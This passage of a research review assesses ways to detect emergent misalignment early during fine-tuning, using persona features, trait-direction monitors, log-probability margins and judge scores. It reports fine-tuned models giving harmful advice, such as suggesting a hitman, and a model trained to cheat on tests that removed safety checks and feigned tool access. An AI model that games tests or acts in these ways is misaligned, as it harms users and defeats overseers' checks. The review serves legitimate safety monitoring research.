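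Using a model's activations to predict its performance can also save time. Testing a model on math or programming problems requires it to write out full answers, which takes far longer than reading the questions. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a small network to read the activations of OLMo-3-7B as it processes a question and predict how often the model would answer correctly. Evaluating a checkpoint this way took about 3 minutes instead of 47. Preparing the predictor took 8.4 hours, so the method would save time overall after about 12 evaluations.

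Across six benchmarks, the predictor had an average AUROC of 0.79 for identifying questions the model would solve at least half the time. A linear probe and a prediction based on loss both scored 0.58. The comparison with loss is not a clear win over behavioral metrics, because Liu and colleagues used the loss on the question, which measures how predictable its wording is. The log-probability of the correct answer would have been a much stronger baseline, and it also takes only one pass through the model.

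The AUROC also measures how well the predictor ranks questions at a single checkpoint. A classifier given only the text of the questions could score well by recognizing which ones are hard, without detecting any change in the model, and neither baseline rules this out. Liu and colleagues also compared their predictor with testing the model on a random 2% of the questions, and report that the predictor's errors were smaller overall. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark for which they held out 64 problems, 2% is about one problem, so the random sample is a weak baseline there.

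The predictor may be most useful for models that reason at length before answering, because log-probability is impractical for them and sampling their answers is slow. On the version of OLMo-3 trained to reason this way, the predictor was 232 times as fast as a full evaluation, and its AUROC stayed close to 0.8.

A developer would still have to check that such a predictor keeps working as the model changes. The predictor Liu and colleagues trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final pretraining checkpoint. But the accuracy of a probe that Ravulapalli and Chadha trained before a model's reinforcement learning on code fell from 86% to 71% over that training. Probes retrained along the way fell only to 79%.

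## Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning usually changes how a model performs one task and little else. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an exception that they call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of held-out requests. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For example, it might tell a user who complained about their husband to consider hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%.

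The flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a class, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. Neither did a model trained on secure code. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

In the earlier cases, the network gained an ability, and a tester could track the log-probability of the right answer to each test question. Here, training changes what the model tends to do, and a harmful reply can take many forms. Early warning also matters more than it does for an ability such as multiplication, where finding out late does little harm. A developer who fine-tunes a coding model has no obvious reason to test its advice about marriage, and could release the model without noticing the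 change.

### Counting harmful replies

Betley's team measures misalignment by sampling replies to eight open-ended questions. A second model, GPT-4o, scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. The team discards replies with a coherence score below 50 and counts each remaining reply as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. Like accuracy, this metric applies a threshold to each reply, and most later studies use some version of it.

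According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, each reply's score before the cut at 30 is an average of the numbers the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging these finer scores across replies could give earlier warning than counting the replies below 30, depending on how the replies change. If all replies get gradually worse, with scores normally distributed and a standard deviation of 10, only 2.3% score below 30 by the time the average has fallen from 90 to 50, so the average would have given a long warning. If instead 2.3% of replies score 5 and the rest stay at 90, the average is 88 and adds almost nothing to the count. The published rates fit either pattern, but the individual judge scores would show which is right.

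### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 64 out of 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most on the test questions. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether its replies became harmful.

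The feature with the strongest effect is called the toxic persona feature because it responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behavior.

To find out how much bad data makes a model misaligned, they kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. At 5% bad examples, the feature's activation rose substantially for both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

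That 0% comes from a coarse test. A grader rates each reply to 44 questions from 1 to 5, and only grades of 4 and 5 count as misaligned. If replies had moved from 1 to 3, the result would still have been 0%. I would first check the average grade at 5% bad data, then the log-probabilities of harmful replies.

The result also doesn't measure lead time during training, because each share of bad data is a separate, finished run. It shows only that the feature responds at a lower share of bad data than the misalignment score does. The run with 5% bad data ended without measurable misalignment, so an alarm during that run would count as a false alarm, unless the feature had detected something that the score missed.

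There is some evidence that an internal feature can reveal a change that a broad misalignment score misses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. On narrower tests, the cheating model was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. The feature had therefore responded to a real change, although these tests of the model's outputs detected it too.

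Finding the feature depended less on hindsight here than in modular addition. The OpenAI team used questions already known to bring out misalignment, and the feature ranked 10th by increase in activation. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, it came 58th. An auditor without the test questions could have found it by reviewing roughly the top 100 features, but would have had less reason to single it out.

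The feature might give a warning even before fine-tuning starts. Adding it to the original model lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Averaged over 6,000 prompts, this change in loss separated incorrect from correct data with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A fair baseline would be a language model that reads the training examples and judges whether the advice is bad.

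### Seven directions and 468 checkpoints

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* follows runs over time, which makes it a more direct test of early warning. Its monitor works as follows:

1. For each of seven traits (honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence), the researchers write five instructions that express the trait and five that contradict it. They pair each with 30 questions and record the original model's activations. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the trait's direction $d_j$.
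2. Every 10 training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations. The shift along each direction since the start is $\Delta s_j = (\bar h_{\text{now}} - \bar h_{\text{start}}) \cdot d_j$.
3. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turns the seven shifts into a predicted rate of misaligned replies. The alarm fires if the prediction exceeds 6%.

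They fitted the monitor on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The test covered 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of the model's replies were misaligned. They compared it with seven families of baseline:

| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUROC |
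|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main axis of the trait shifts | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Single "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Overall size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of weight changes, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main axes of the activation shifts | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
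| Seven axes fitted to the misalignment rates | 19.8% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The trait monitor is the best of these, but its advantage depends on the random forest. A linear fit to the same seven shifts missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

None of the baselines is a fine-grained behavioral metric. Only training loss is computed from the model's outputs, and it measures how well the model reproduces its training examples, not how it answers other questions. Losses on different datasets also aren't comparable, so a loss that accompanies misalignment in a model trained on medical advice may not indicate misalignment in one trained on financial advice.

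Loss may be more informative within a single dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong case of a run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. A developer who had fine-tuned on the same data before might find the loss curve more useful than its 47% miss rate suggests.

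Zhang and colleagues also report that activations recorded before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions will be afterward. This could help a tester choose questions, but it doesn't predict when the change will happen. As with the predictor of test scores in OLMo, a classifier given only the wording of the questions might do as well.

### How noisy the trait monitor's target is

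The monitor's median lead of zero depends on when the observed misalignment rate crossed 6%, which is uncertain because the researchers sampled only one reply to each of 72 questions. If all 72 replies count, a checkpoint is labeled dangerous when at least five are misaligned. A model with a true rate of 10% would produce fewer than five misaligned replies about 14% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would produce at least five about 6% of the time. These errors are enough to shift the crossing by one or more checkpoints, which are 10 steps apart, in either direction.

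Sampling more replies would also allow a lower alarm threshold. In a run where the rate rises gradually, an alarm set at 3% and based on thousands of replies should fire before the rate reaches 6%. The trait monitor could then give its warning later than that alarm. But sampling thousands of replies at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, and the researchers present their monitor mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full test.

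A finer behavioral score already exists for the same 468 checkpoints. This Safety Score grades replies to 140 prompts as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the grades. It was used to confirm that the monitor is not tied to one test, and the two agree on whether a checkpoint is dangerous in 96.4% of cases. Comparing when this score first clearly drops with when the monitor first raises an alarm would give a rough estimate of the added lead time without any new training.

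### False alarms and new settings

The evidence on false alarms is better than in most of the literature on early warnings. All five of the monitor's false alarms came in runs that later crossed 6%, and none came in the 12 runs that stayed below it. But those 12 runs were an easy test, because they all used the same dataset of number sequences, which hardly changed these models' activations.

In a harder experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model on reckless advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. Training on the safe answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones. Across all four models, the monitor still gave false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints, and it missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. The monitor therefore responds to more than how far the activations move.

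It is less reliable outside the conditions it was fitted for:

- The main runs trained only small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. The activations had shifted almost as far as they would go by step 10, the first time anyone measured them.
- On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, a random forest fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on runs of the larger model reduced this to 16.4%.
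- When they fitted the monitor without any harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%, because three of the four models then had few or no dangerous examples to learn from.

The last result matters most for early warning, because a developer needs runs that have already gone wrong to fit the monitor, and no such runs exist for a new kind of failure.

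### Behavioral tests that change first

Some tests of outputs also change before the broad misalignment score. The OpenAI team tested their models on a wider set of 179 prompts. As the share of insecure code in the training data increased, the score for code vulnerabilities was the first to rise above that of a model trained on secure code. The team suggests that narrow misalignment may appear slightly before broad misalignment. As with the persona feature, the order is by share of bad data, and the team doesn't compare the two signals directly.

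*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a similar order over training time: on average, 93% of the improvement on the narrow task came before any broad misalignment appeared. The paper covers models from four families, fine-tuned on insecure code for 40 steps with a checkpoint every five. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early could have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the improvement on the task.

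Betley's team, by contrast, doubt that stopping training early would be a good remedy. In their runs, the ability to write insecure code also began to change before misalignment did, but it kept improving afterward. The two studies used different models and training settings. The length of the safe period also depends on the test, because a test with few replies will miss misalignment while it is still rare.

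The narrow skill would be a poor warning sign of broad misalignment because it improves in every run that works as intended, whether or not the misalignment follows. A developer can use it to decide when to start sampling replies to other questions, but not to predict what those replies will show.

### The log-probability of a harmful reply

Log-probability can only be measured for a fixed text. Betley's team provided that text in two formats when they tracked the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In the multiple-choice format, the model saw a question with a harmless and a harmful option in random order, and the team recorded the log-probability of the harmful option's letter. In the pivotal-token format, they wrote the start of a reply that the next word would make harmless or harmful. For example, after "You could consider hiring a", they recorded the log-probability of "hitman";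 the harmless alternative was "therapist".

These metrics can detect changes far too small to find by sampling. In one of the two formats, the plotted values range from about −25 to −15. Even at −15, the harmful choice has a probability of about one in three million.

But the early movement was not specific to misalignment. The researchers trained some models on insecure code and others on secure code, and evaluated them every 10 steps. The log-probabilities changed rapidly at first in both groups, so an alarm triggered by that change would have gone off in both. The groups diverged only after about step 40, when the log-probabilities kept rising with insecure code but leveled off or fell with secure code.

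The sampled replies began to distinguish the two groups at about the same point, so log-probability gave no obviously earlier warning than sampling here. But the sampling was unusually thorough. With 1,000 replies to each of eight questions, the standard error on a misalignment rate of 1% is about 0.1 percentage points. With 72 replies it would be 1.2 points. Log-probability may be most useful as a substitute for thousands of samples, because it takes less compute and needs no judge.

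The first 40 steps also illustrate the worry from the 2022 forum debate that the log-probability of a harmful text can rise just because the model has become more fluent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a metric that removes much of this effect. For each prompt $x$, it takes one misaligned reply $y^m$ and one aligned reply $y^a$, and computes

$$S = \frac{1}{|y^m|}\log P(y^m \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^a|}\log P(y^a \mid x),$$

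where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a reply. The metric is the change in $S$ since before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises the average log-probability per token by 0.4 for both replies, $S$ stays the same.

Averaging over tokens dilutes the change, because most of the words in a harmful reply are harmless. Suppose a 50-token reply turns harmful at a single word, and fine-tuning raises that word's log-probability from −6 to −2. The word's probability rises from 0.25% to 13.5%, but the reply's average log-probability rises by only 0.08. The pivotal-token format avoids this dilution, and a tester could subtract the log-probability of the harmless word there too. The difference between "hitman" and "therapist" is the same kind of margin as the one between "are" and "is" in Pythia.

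A model's preference between two fixed replies doesn't measure how often it behaves harmfully, because it can come to prefer the harmful reply and still produce neither. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* makes the same point and measures sampled replies separately. Log-probability could still serve as an early warning if it reliably rises before the rate of harmful sampled replies does, and stays flat when that rate isn't going to rise.

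*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows one way to control false alarms. It measures how often a model picks the misaligned option on 200 multiple-choice questions, with 20 samples per question. One requirement for counting a change as misalignment is that it is larger than the change produced by fine-tuning on harmless factual data. The study uses this rule to score forecasts made from the training data, but a developer could also apply it at every checkpoint.

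### Internal signals that did not match the behavior

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question both the robustness of emergent misalignment and two internal signals that Turner and colleagues reported in 2025. To test whether the signals would mark the moments when behavior changed, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the cycle in the opposite order.

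One signal is the size of the gradients. Rao's team found no clear spike apart from one near step 200 that they consider spurious. The other signal is a sudden turn in the path of the weights. In the simplest runs, fine-tuning adjusts a pair of vectors, so one can subtract a vector's current position from its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between these two differences is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed.

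This cosine also spiked near step 200 in the first phase, but the spike did not line up with the misalignment rate and did not recur in later phases. The cosine kept fluctuating whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Computing it at a given step also requires the weights from five steps later, which would delay any alarm based on it.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it was sensitive to superficial features of the data. At first, training on about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

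The study's results are a good reason to distrust gradient spikes and sudden turns in the weights as early warnings. They are weaker evidence about persona features or trait directions, which the study did not test. The study uses one model and mostly one dataset. It also appears to compare the cosine from runs with a single small adapter against a misalignment curve from runs with larger ones, although this may be a labeling error.

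Rao's team turned to internal signals partly because they believe that alignment has no smooth, continuous metric. That claim is too strong, because the judge's scores before the threshold is applied and the log-probability margin are both continuous. Both measure harm imperfectly, but so does the misalignment rate, which is the standard for every internal alarm discussed here.

### A fair test

Researchers could settle the comparison by running an internal monitor and a fine-grained behavioral metric on the same checkpoints, with false-alarm rates matched. The trait monitor was trained on earlier runs whose misalignment rates the researchers had measured at each checkpoint, so the behavioral metric should be trained on such runs too. A researcher could write pairs of harmless and harmful replies for each of the seven traits, compute seven log-probability margins at each checkpoint, and fit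 the same random forest to them. Internal monitoring takes far less compute than sampling and judging replies, but it saves much less over this metric, because scoring 115 pairs takes 230 short passes through the model, compared with 115 for the trait monitor.

The event also needs a better definition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out any on the subject of the fine-tuning data. It also tracks coherence, refusals and general capability, so that a model that has just become worse at answering doesn't count as misaligned. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate had quite different profiles across the eight behaviors. An alarm tuned to the overall rate could therefore be early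 for one behavior and late for another.

EMERGE counts a reply as misaligned if it scores below 30, the usual cutoff. It computes each score from the judge's full set of probabilities, so a researcher could average the scores instead of applying the cutoff. Saving checkpoints every step or two at the start of training would cover the period in which full fine-tuning moves the activations. Answers in the harmful and harmless datasets should also have similar lengths, given what Rao's team found.

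The largest gap in the evidence is the shortage of harmless runs. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm goes off in fewer than 5% of harmless runs, a researcher needs 59 such runs with no alarms. The trait-monitoring study had 12 in its main test and 12 more in the extreme-sports experiment. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models and prepared harmless versions of 12 of their 13 datasets, which gives 96 harmless runs, each matched to a harmful one. They compare models only before and after fine-tuning, but repeating those runs and saving checkpoints during training would provide enough data to measure the false-alarm rate and the added lead time.
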